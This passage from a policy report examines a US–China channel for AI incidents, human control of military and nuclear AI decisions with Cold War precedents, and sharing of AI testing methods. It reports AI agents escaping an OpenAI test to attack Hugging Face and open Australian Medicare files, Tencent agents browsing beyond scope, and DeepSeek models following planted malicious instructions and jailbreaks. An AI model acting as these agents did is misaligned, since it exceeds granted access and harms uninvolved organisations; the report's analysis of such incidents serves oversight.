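Some threats will come from terrorists or other groups rather than from a company in either country. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If a terrorist group got hold of a dangerous model, an intelligence agency would probably learn of it first and might not want to share the information.

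### Writing a message the other side will believe

A useful first warning could be short. It should cover what happened and when, whether the agent is still active, what it may reach next and how to recognise and block it. It doesn't need to explain how the model works. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tension is high, but only if both sides protect sensitive information. A government will send fewer warnings if its earlier ones leak to the foreign press.

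The bigger difficulty is judging intent, because a government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose and wanted to avoid retaliation would also claim that an agent had escaped by accident. No channel can remove that problem, but a warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, or if it contains the details needed to shut the agent out, since sending such a warning would wreck a real attacker's own operation.

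The receiving office should confirm at once that the message has arrived, which commits it to nothing. A proper answer may take days. If the rules don't separate confirming receipt from answering, an officer who is afraid of giving the wrong answer may not reply at all.

Sisson proposes that communication quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly important infrastructure. But a leader who calls before engineers understand the problem may give an assurance that turns out to be false.

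### What the channel would have carried in 2026

The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had then reported to the government within 72 hours, as New York will soon require, officials would have known by 23 July. California's 15-day deadline would have given OpenAI until 4 August, if the state's law applied.

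Even then, Washington might have sent Beijing nothing. The victim was an American company, nobody was hurt, and the incident would not have met Chan's threshold, though it would have met Triolo's, which covers intrusions in either country. A short notice on 21 or 22 July would still have had some value, because Chinese companies could have used it to check whether the agents had also broken into their systems.

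The incident would have been more worrying if the target had been a Chinese company that hosts AI models. Chinese officials could have known by 11 July that hundreds of coordinated agents had attacked the company, nine days before anyone at OpenAI identified the agents. If they had asked the US government about the attack, it could honestly have replied on 12 July that it had not ordered the attack and was asking the AI companies about it. That reply would not have been very reassuring, but it would have been better than silence. China's question might also have shortened the search, because only a few American companies could have run such a test, and US officials could have sent all of them the technical traces the same day.

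Notification took longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. The delay wasn't due to the lack of a hotline, since Australia is a close American ally with plenty of ways to reach Washington. Only better monitoring would have helped if OpenAI took most of that time to notice, but a legal deadline for reporting might have helped if it knew earlier. It isn't clear that either incident would have triggered California's duty to report, since no one was injured.

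A US–China channel would not have helped warn Australia, which is not part of it. If the files had been Chinese, China would have had twelve weeks to find the intrusion itself and would probably have taken it for espionage. An American explanation on the 84th day would then have sounded like an excuse.

### What Washington and Moscow built

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". That hotline was originally a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. They chose text because people mishear speech and interpreters make mistakes under pressure. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators exchanged test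 messages every hour, often passages of literature, so each side knew that the line worked and that someone was alert at the other end.

The hotline helped during the Middle East war of June 1967. On the fourth day, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft and might have misread their purpose. A warning about an AI incident would likewise be meant to prevent a misreading. But leaders could still lie over the hotline. When Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops.

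The 1963 memorandum did not specify when to send a message. An agreement on nuclear accidents, signed in September 1971, partly addressed this. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to report signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create the same risk, and give advance notice of some missile tests. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could ask the other for information.

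The 1971 agreement needed few technical definitions because it tied the most urgent warnings to the risk of war. An AI version might require immediate notice of any AI system that is acting without authority in a way the other country could mistake for an attack. That would cover a silent AI agent in a power network and exclude most minor incidents at companies. Each country would still have to judge what the other might think. No accidental nuclear detonation has ever tested the 1971 clause.

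The American and Soviet navies reached the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972, after years of harassing each other's ships and aircraft. In 1967, an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement barred commanders from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and established signals for announcing manoeuvres. It set no minimum distance between ships because the governments could not agree on one. Instead, officers from both navies met every year to review incidents and complaints. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and naval officers on both sides credited the agreement with making encounters safer. American and Chinese AI specialists could work in the same way, starting with a rough definition of an incident and refining it each year using real cases.

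The closest model for the channel's daily work is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to set up. They opened the following spring, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Defence Ministry. Duty officers work there around the clock and exchange standard notices about missile tests, inspections and movements of weapons. Under the New START treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices in twelve years, nearly six a day, and hardly any of them needed a president's attention.

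This routine has continued even when relations were very bad. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. But the Pentagon confirmed that Russia still gave brief notice through the risk reduction channel before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The Kremlin said the notice was automatic and came about 30 minutes before the launch.

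Obama and Vladimir Putin also agreed in 2013 to use the same link for serious cyber incidents. In October 2016 the White House used it to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The message got through, but it is unclear whether it changed what Russia did.

### Why China did not answer in 2001 and 2023

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers. Although the two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, the officers did not take Prueher's calls, and he did not get to see a Chinese official until about twelve hours after the collision.

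The defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008, but it did not help in the next crisis. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

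Several things probably lie behind these silences:

- **Authority.** Chinese officers may not discuss a crisis with foreigners until the Party leadership has settled its position, and that takes time.
- **The wrong counterpart.** China's defence minister does not command its forces. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from a Washington think tank, suggests that this mismatch in standing is probably why Pete Hegseth, who now heads the Pentagon, held no separate meeting with the minister in Beijing in May 2026.
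- **Distrust of the purpose.** Chinese officials have compared military hotlines to seat belts that encourage reckless driving. They would prefer American planes and ships to stay away from China's coast.
- **Punishment.** Refusing a call shows displeasure at little cost, much like suspending talks over Taiwan.

Distrust of the channel's purpose should matter less for AI, because a warning about an escaped AI agent doesn't help the American navy operate near China. But the authority problem would be just as serious.

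China sends some military warnings. It has had an agreement with Russia on advance notice of missile launches since 2009, and it gave the United States some notice before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. Calls arranged in advance have also worked. In late 2020 the Chinese military asked to speak with General Mark Milley, the top American officer. The call took place on 8 January 2021, eight days after the request, and Milley assured his counterpart that the United States was stable and did not intend to attack. Planned notices and scheduled calls give Chinese officials time to get approval, and they don't have that time in the first hours of a crisis.

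The balloon also shows that an explanation can do little good without evidence. On 3 February 2023, China said publicly that the balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials did not accept this and called it a spy balloon. Milley later acknowledged that winds might have carried it over the United States, so China's explanation may have been partly true.

### What needs the president and what a duty officer can do

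The Chinese end of the incident channel should therefore be an office that can accept a message without asking permission. The national cybersecurity emergency team already handles urgent technical warnings and seems better placed than the trade negotiators or the defence ministry. Triolo expects the channel to need some dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association had no such staff of its own in 2025, so it would have to hire some first.

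On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, has the technical knowledge. The State Department's risk reduction centre has round-the-clock staff and decades of experience working with Moscow. The two belong to different departments, so the White House would have to choose between them or make them share the work.

| Task | Who can do it in Washington |
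|---|---|
| Open the channel and name the American office | White House |
| Agree with Beijing on the list of reportable events | White House, with advice from technical agencies |
| Decide in advance which secret details a warning may include | White House, with the intelligence agencies |
| Send test messages, confirm receipt, pass on routine notices | Duty officers |
| Ask and answer technical questions | Specialists from the agencies and companies |
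| Warn China of an event on the agreed list | Duty officers, if they have standing orders |
| Assure China that the United States did not intend an attack | President or a senior official acting for the president |
| Speak to Xi | President |

The standing orders matter most for speed. If every warning needs approval from the National Security Council staff, an alert on a Saturday night could wait for a meeting on Monday. Duty officers could instead be allowed to send a warning as soon as an event matches the list, and the delay would then depend on the company and its reporting deadline. A president may hesitate to give a junior official that freedom with China, and leaders in Beijing are likely to hesitate more. The two governments could begin with test messages, which reveal nothing and don't require an agreed definition of an incident. A few months of tests would at least show whether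 someone answers at night.

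## Keeping humans in control of nuclear and other military decisions

The incident channel deals mainly with accidents. American and Chinese presidents have also made two promises to keep people in charge of military decisions, a written one about nuclear weapons in 2024 and a spoken one about military operations in 2026.

### The Lima statement of 2024

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The two governments' summaries use nearly the same words, so officials had probably agreed on the wording beforehand.

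Little is public about how Biden and Xi reached their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Newspapers had predicted a similar pledge at the Woodside summit a year earlier, but none came. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, asked China and Russia to match a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had already made. China suspended its arms control talks with Washington in July. In September about 60 countries endorsed a text on military AI in Seoul that included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but China declined to join them. Xi agreed to a similar sentence with Biden two months later.

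Perhaps Xi preferred to make this promise to an American president rather than to a conference. The Lima statement's narrower wording may also have helped. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Western commitment covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision.

Under the Lima wording, AI may still tell a leader that an attack has begun. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. If software had given the Soviet leader a confident summary of the same data, he would have kept full control over his decision but based it on a false warning. This gap in the wording is becoming more important for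 China, which the Pentagon believes is preparing to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy's missiles land.

AI may also draw up the options from which a leader chooses, and a leader could even decide in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which leaders could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker. A government could replace those officers with software and argue that a human made the decision by switching the system on.

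### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The second promise covers far more than nuclear weapons, but its wording is much less certain. In his television interview the day after the summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

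The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention weapons. It says Xi called for human control of AI, but not that the two leaders agreed on it.

A White House social media account posted Bessent's remark, but the White House did not answer a request for more detail (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" that day because, he said, the technology "may be too super" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

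The understanding remains unwritten, although the leaders put other military matters in writing on the day of the summit. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI. Russia may have objected to including it, or nobody may have proposed it.

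Bessent is probably right that the leaders discussed the subject and broadly agreed, because he was in the room when they met and Beijing is not known to have contradicted him. But his exact words are not a reliable guide to the terms.

### "Major", "launched" and "involved"

Those words also differ from one sentence to the next. The first version covers every military decision AI makes, which would include a ship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile. Both navies have such guns and are unlikely to give them up. The second covers only "major" actions. The third covers only the launch of an operation, so AI could choose all the targets once a general had launched it.

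Nobody has explained what makes an operation major. A definition based on consequences would work better than one based on the number of troops, since a small attack on a missile-warning satellite could be more dangerous than a large battle at sea. The promise could, for example, cover any attack on the other country's territory, nuclear forces or command systems.

Bessent's phrase uses the weakest word, "involved", which applies whether a person chooses the target, approves a machine's choice, or watches a screen and can stop an attack. Engineers usually call the first two arrangements a human "in the loop" and the third a human "on the loop".

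American officials also disagree about what "autonomous" means. Tan warned in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon is. If American officials can't agree, Chinese officials are unlikely to have come to the same understanding of the term as their American counterparts in an hour's conversation through interpreters.

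### Ten minutes in the Taiwan Strait

Suppose China blockades Taiwan and an American admiral commands ships nearby. His AI system reports that 40 Chinese missile launchers have left their shelters. It estimates an 85 per cent chance that they will fire at his ships within ten minutes, and it recommends striking first.

He has at most 15 seconds for each launcher. He can't examine the satellite images himself, and the system has been right in every exercise he remembers. If he refuses and the system is right, thousands of sailors may die. He approves the whole list after eight minutes.

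A human was involved, and a human launched the operation, so the United States has kept the promise in all three of Bessent's versions. But the admiral contributed almost nothing to the decision, and the system may have been wrong about the launchers. Perhaps a Chinese AI system had predicted an American strike from the movements of the admiral's ships and recommended dispersing the launchers, and a Chinese general had approved that just as quickly.

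The Lima statement would not have helped either. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If some of the 40 launchers carried it, Beijing might think Washington was trying to destroy its nuclear forces. Xi could then decide to use the rest, and this would be consistent with the statement because a human would be making the decision.

Something similar happened on a small scale in March 2003, when an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its system classified the plane as a hostile missile. People operated the battery but had very little time to decide. A British inquiry found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and to trust the system.

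Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. A useful definition would have to give the person deciding evidence that doesn't come from the same AI system, enough time to examine it, and a real chance to say no without ruining their career. The two governments could accept a slower response for the largest decisions, but an admiral whose ships are under threat would find that much harder.

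### American rules on military AI

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that these weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban them, and it doesn't always require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many such weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them. Because the directive is about weapons, software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it.

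The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews. The deadline was in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

The same memorandum cancelled Biden's policy on AI for national security "and associated guidance". Biden's guidance had forbidden agencies to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, including informing him. Trump's memorandum apparently cancelled that ban too, although a classified annex may restore it.

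In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions. This statement of policy carries no penalties. It supports the Lima promise but doesn't mention early warning.

The US armed forces are planning for more autonomy. A targeting manual they revised in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. According to the manual, the speed of war may also require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the present and the manual describes a possible future, so both statements can be true.

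Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants an Autonomous Warfare Command. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* gives a target date of October 2027 for a path to the command, and says the Army wants to speed up autonomous artillery and missile systems for fiscal year 2028. On 2 December, less than two weeks after Bessent's interview, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set the first deadlines. The Shenzhen promise, as Bessent described it, demands so little that none of this breaks it.

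### Chinese doctrine on military AI

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have to rely on official papers and the writings of military scholars. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare", or war shaped by AI, was on the horizon. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. That speed is hard to reconcile with giving commanders time to think, a problem the Pentagon also faces.

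China has sounded stricter in diplomacy. In 2018 it told a UN meeting in Geneva that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn and expand their own abilities in ways people don't expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off.

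There are still reasons to think Chinese leaders care about human control. The Party insists on absolute command of the armed forces, and a machine that started a battle by itself would clearly threaten that command. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese articles for a 2024 study and found that many defence experts worried about unreliable AI and accidental escalation. These articles show that the debate exists, but they do not show what orders Chinese commanders have.

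### The 1998 pledge on nuclear targets

Washington and Beijing have made a promise about weapons that could not be verified before. On 27 June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that they would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Clinton had made a similar arrangement with Russia in 1994. China had earlier wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but it accepted the targeting pledge without one.

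Neither side could check where the other's missiles were aimed, because a target is only data in a computer, and either side could restore the old targets within minutes. The one practical benefit on the American side was that a missile launched by accident would probably fall into the ocean instead of on a Chinese city. The benefit on the Chinese side was smaller, because China then stored its warheads separately from its few long-range missiles.

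The pledge didn't prevent a crisis in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government said the bombing was a mistake, and China suspended military contacts and arms control talks. But neither government withdrew the pledge, and Barack Obama and Hu Jintao repeated it in 2009. It isn't known whether the pledge ever changed a war plan, and it may have lasted simply because it was easy to keep.

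### Is an uncheckable promise worth making?

Sceptics can say much the same about Lima and Shenzhen. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so both countries would keep people in charge of that decision anyway. Both militaries are tempted to automate conventional weapons, but the wording on those is loose enough to permit nearly everything they plan. The promise might also make people feel safer than they are.

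Supporters can reply that a promise may work inside a government even if foreigners can't check it. An American or Chinese officer who thinks a new system leaves too little time for judgement could cite his own president's promise, which would carry more weight in writing. The promise also gives the two militaries a specific subject to discuss. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News, and officers in those talks could begin with what counts as "major". China might find this easier than talks about the size of its arsenal. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way nuclear negotiations "neither fair nor realistic" while China has far fewer weapons than America and Russia.

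The promise to keep people involved in all major attacks implies that any such attack is somebody's decision. If a government's AI system fired by mistake, that government would have to admit that it had broken its promise or let the other side believe the attack was deliberate. Neither government has addressed this problem in public. The text should require a warning through the incident channel when human control fails, and say that an honest warning will not count as proof of hostile intent.

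The nuclear promise seems worth keeping and extending to early warning, where a change in procedure could prevent a real mistake. The Shenzhen understanding is worth little until the governments write it down and define its terms.

### Why the promise needs the commander-in-chief

Congress can provide part of this guarantee. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June to protect human judgement and accountability in the armed forces. Frudd reports that neither had passed by late November. If Congress passed a strong version, a later president could not revoke it alone. It would be a better guarantee than anything Bessent said on television, but Congress can't negotiate a matching commitment from China.

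Companies can do less to keep humans in control of military decisions. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that humans make the final decision to use force. Trump's June memorandum now directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the armed forces depend on. A supplier can refuse to sell, but it can't make the United States keep a promise about how commanders use the systems they have bought.

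As commander-in-chief, the president can give orders that bind every admiral who might have ten minutes to make a military decision. Trump could begin without a new negotiation. He could use the yearly review of Directive 3000.09 to have the Pentagon define a "major military operation" and state what a human must know before approving one. He could then send Xi the unclassified text and ask for the Chinese equivalent.

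## Sharing methods for testing and securing AI systems

In November Bessent also promised an exchange of practices for testing models before release. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would deal with misuse of the technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced an exchange since. In Shenzhen Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

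The risks of sharing "best practices" differ greatly depending on whether the term means a two-page checklist or the questions that American weapons specialists ask a model to find out whether it can help build a weapon.

### What each side could hand over

To test a model for dangerous abilities, testers write tasks, give the model tools, try to get its best performance (which researchers call elicitation) and compare its score with a limit. A general description of this process reveals little, but the tasks themselves can reveal a lot, because a good question about biological weapons shows which steps specialists consider hard. Elicitation methods can be sensitive too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is useful in tests but also makes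 models better at many ordinary tasks.

The two sides could also exchange incident analyses, which explain why a system exceeded its limits and how its developer fixed the fault. In October 2026 security researchers reported that a "fleet" of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports Tencent's reply that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during its evaluation of other developers' models. Tencent said it had found no deliberate targeting. OpenAI's agents had also escaped during a test in July. If Tencent's account is right, engineers in the two countries have had related accidents and could learn from each other. But an honest analysis can embarrass a company and show attackers its weak points. Kyle Chan says Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that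 might hurt their reputation" abroad.

Safeguards against misuse are easier to discuss in outline than in detail. Without explaining how their filters work, the governments could agree on which biological and cyber requests every model should refuse. A list of known ways around a filter would help engineers in the other country fix the same weaknesses, but until they did, people could also use the list to misuse models.

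Developers of closed models also have to protect their weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for storing weights securely, and methods that would let an outsider confirm the protection without seeing the weights. Companies would have to keep their specific defences secret. China might have less use for such standards at present, since most of its best models are open.

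### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers mostly at Western universities and think tanks, judged each kind of cooperation by four risks:

1. It could make the most capable AI systems more powerful.
2. It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It could expose secrets about something else, such as a power network or a weapon.
4. It could give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

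| Kind of work | More powerful AI | Help to a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

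Protocols ranked as the easiest area for cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification methods came next because they usually confirm a claim about a system without improving it. Evaluations can require specialist knowledge of weapons or hacking. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, has so many uses that a partner could misuse it. The group concluded that protocols and verification were the easier areas, but did not advise against working on the others.

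These ratings are judgements about broad categories. "Evaluations" covers both tests for false or biased answers, which few governments would mind sharing, and tests of whether a model can attack a power network. The group also did not compare the benefits, so the safest exchange might not be the most useful one. Even protocols can be risky to share, since governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

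*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, is more cautious and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting. Bessent's promise could fit that advice or go well beyond it, because he mentioned both "best practices" and the evaluation of advanced models.

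### A containment checklist and a set of virus questions

A checklist for testing AI agents would be safe to share. It might tell testers to cut the agent off from the open internet, keep logs where the agent can't alter them, sound an alarm if it contacts an outside address, and put a named engineer in charge of shutting it down. None of this makes a model more capable or gives one country a lead. Each laboratory could leave out the layout of its network, and nobody would need access to anyone else's computers. Both countries would benefit, because an agent that escapes in one country can end up in the other's systems.

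A set of questions about making a virus spread more easily would not be safe to share. Suppose American specialists had written 200 such questions, with correct answers and the prompts that get the most out of a model. Chinese engineers could use the prompts to improve their own models, and the scores to measure progress towards a dangerous ability, though the set probably wouldn't make the world's best models much more powerful. The answers could reveal what American biodefence laboratories know. A Chinese developer could also train its model to fail these particular questions so that it appeared safe. If the set leaked, terrorists could study it.

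One possible compromise is a secure computing environment in which one side runs its test questions on the other side's model and neither side can copy anything. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials that kept test data private in this way. Even then, each government would learn something about the model's strength from the scores.

### How Moscow learned about permissive action links

Washington has faced this kind of choice with nuclear weapons. *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when countries help rivals make their nuclear arsenals safer. His best-known case is the permissive action link, a lock that disables a nuclear weapon until someone enters a code.

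American engineers developed these locks after members of Congress toured bases in Europe in 1960 and found American warheads on allied aircraft with very little to prevent unauthorised use. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted.

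In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, discussed the locks on American nuclear weapons in a speech at the University of Michigan. American scientists reportedly also raised them with Soviet colleagues at private meetings. The early locks were simple, so knowing the basic idea could help Soviet engineers a lot. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Ding, write that the Americans could explain the locks without revealing sensitive information about their weapons. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but it is unclear how much the American disclosures contributed to them.

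Later versions of the locks were much more complex and sat deep inside the warhead, so an engineer could hardly explain how to fit one without discussing the warhead's design. Much of the knowledge was also tacit, meaning that people learn it by working beside experienced colleagues and can't fully write it down. Ding argues that governments can share a simple safety technology at a distance, but sharing a complex one requires close, trusting contact between scientists. Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in the American locks in the 1990s, but Washington did not share them.

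### The laboratory exchanges with China

Scientists from the two countries did work together on other nuclear problems. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, until 1997. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that nuclear cooperation began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer and "eager to learn".

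In the mid-1990s, with the Clinton administration's approval, Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories began a programme with their Chinese counterparts. They worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on ways to check compliance with arms control agreements. In Beijing in 1998, the two sides demonstrated a joint system for protecting nuclear material.

The programme collapsed a year later. In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a report accusing China of stealing design information on the most advanced American warheads. It described scientific exchanges as one of the ways China collected secrets. All nine members, from both parties, had approved it. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month gave Beijing its own reason to break off contacts.

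The Cox report was weak evidence against this programme. The most famous allegation of theft concerned the W-88, a submarine missile warhead, and rested on a Chinese document from 1988, years before the programme began. Scholars at Stanford University also found factual errors and unsupported conclusions in the report. American intelligence agencies did conclude that spying had helped China's weapons work, but they could not determine how much. The laboratories may have lost their programme largely because of leaks elsewhere.

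Some cooperation later revived on the narrower subject of keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes such work between Stanford and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020. The two governments also opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, reports that rivalry has since derailed official engagement, but that experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

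### Why the first transfer worked

Good relations don't explain the difference, since McNaughton spoke two months after the Cuban missile crisis. Official approval doesn't fully explain it either, because both administrations had authorised what their people did.

The form of the exchange probably mattered more. In 1962 American officials released a single chosen idea, which did not require Soviet visitors to enter American laboratories. The programme with China depended on repeated visits between weapons scientists, and each visit gave critics a reason for suspicion. Clinton's officials had the power to authorise the visits but were unable to win Congress's trust.

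The containment checklist is closer to the idea McNaughton released, because engineers can write it down and use it without meeting. Skill in testing is harder to write down. An experienced tester can often tell whether a model failed because it lacks an ability or because the prompt was poor, and that judgement is easier to learn by working together. The same kind of close contact failed politically in 1999. RAND nevertheless concludes from the locks that a record of contact between experts can make later cooperation possible.

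### American tests of Chinese models

American officials can test China's open models without Beijing's help. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Agents built on the most secure of them were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

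Chinese engineers could fix the faults these results show. But CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI. That made it easier for Beijing to treat the exercise as propaganda. Chinese officials usually respond to American criticism of their AI by accusing Washington of politicising technology, and are not known to have answered CAISI's figures one by one. People inside China can criticise the same models. The start-up Fangcun AI published its own safety tests of DeepSeek there in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times.

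CAISI could send future results to the Chinese developer before publishing them, as security researchers often do when they find a software flaw. This would make it harder to combine testing with a sales pitch for American AI, which remains a strong temptation. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times.

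Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models. China would therefore gain most from American test results, while the United States would gain most from seeing Chinese models before their release.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale, a charge Beijing rejected.

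Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, and it is unclear how much copying has contributed to Chinese models. But the accusation makes joint testing harder, because testers and copiers both send a model large numbers of difficult questions and save the answers. A Chinese laboratory with access to an American model for safety tests could later use those answers for training. The two sides could reduce the risk by limiting the number of questions, or by testing only whether the model refuses dangerous requests, since a copier learns very little from a refusal.

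In November, on the Sunday before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners promised in a declaration to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. When the State Department launched the partnership, it had said that it did not mean to isolate any one country. Chinese officials may find that hard to believe, but a government can reasonably share a safety checklist with a country it suspects of theft.

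### Who has to approve an exchange

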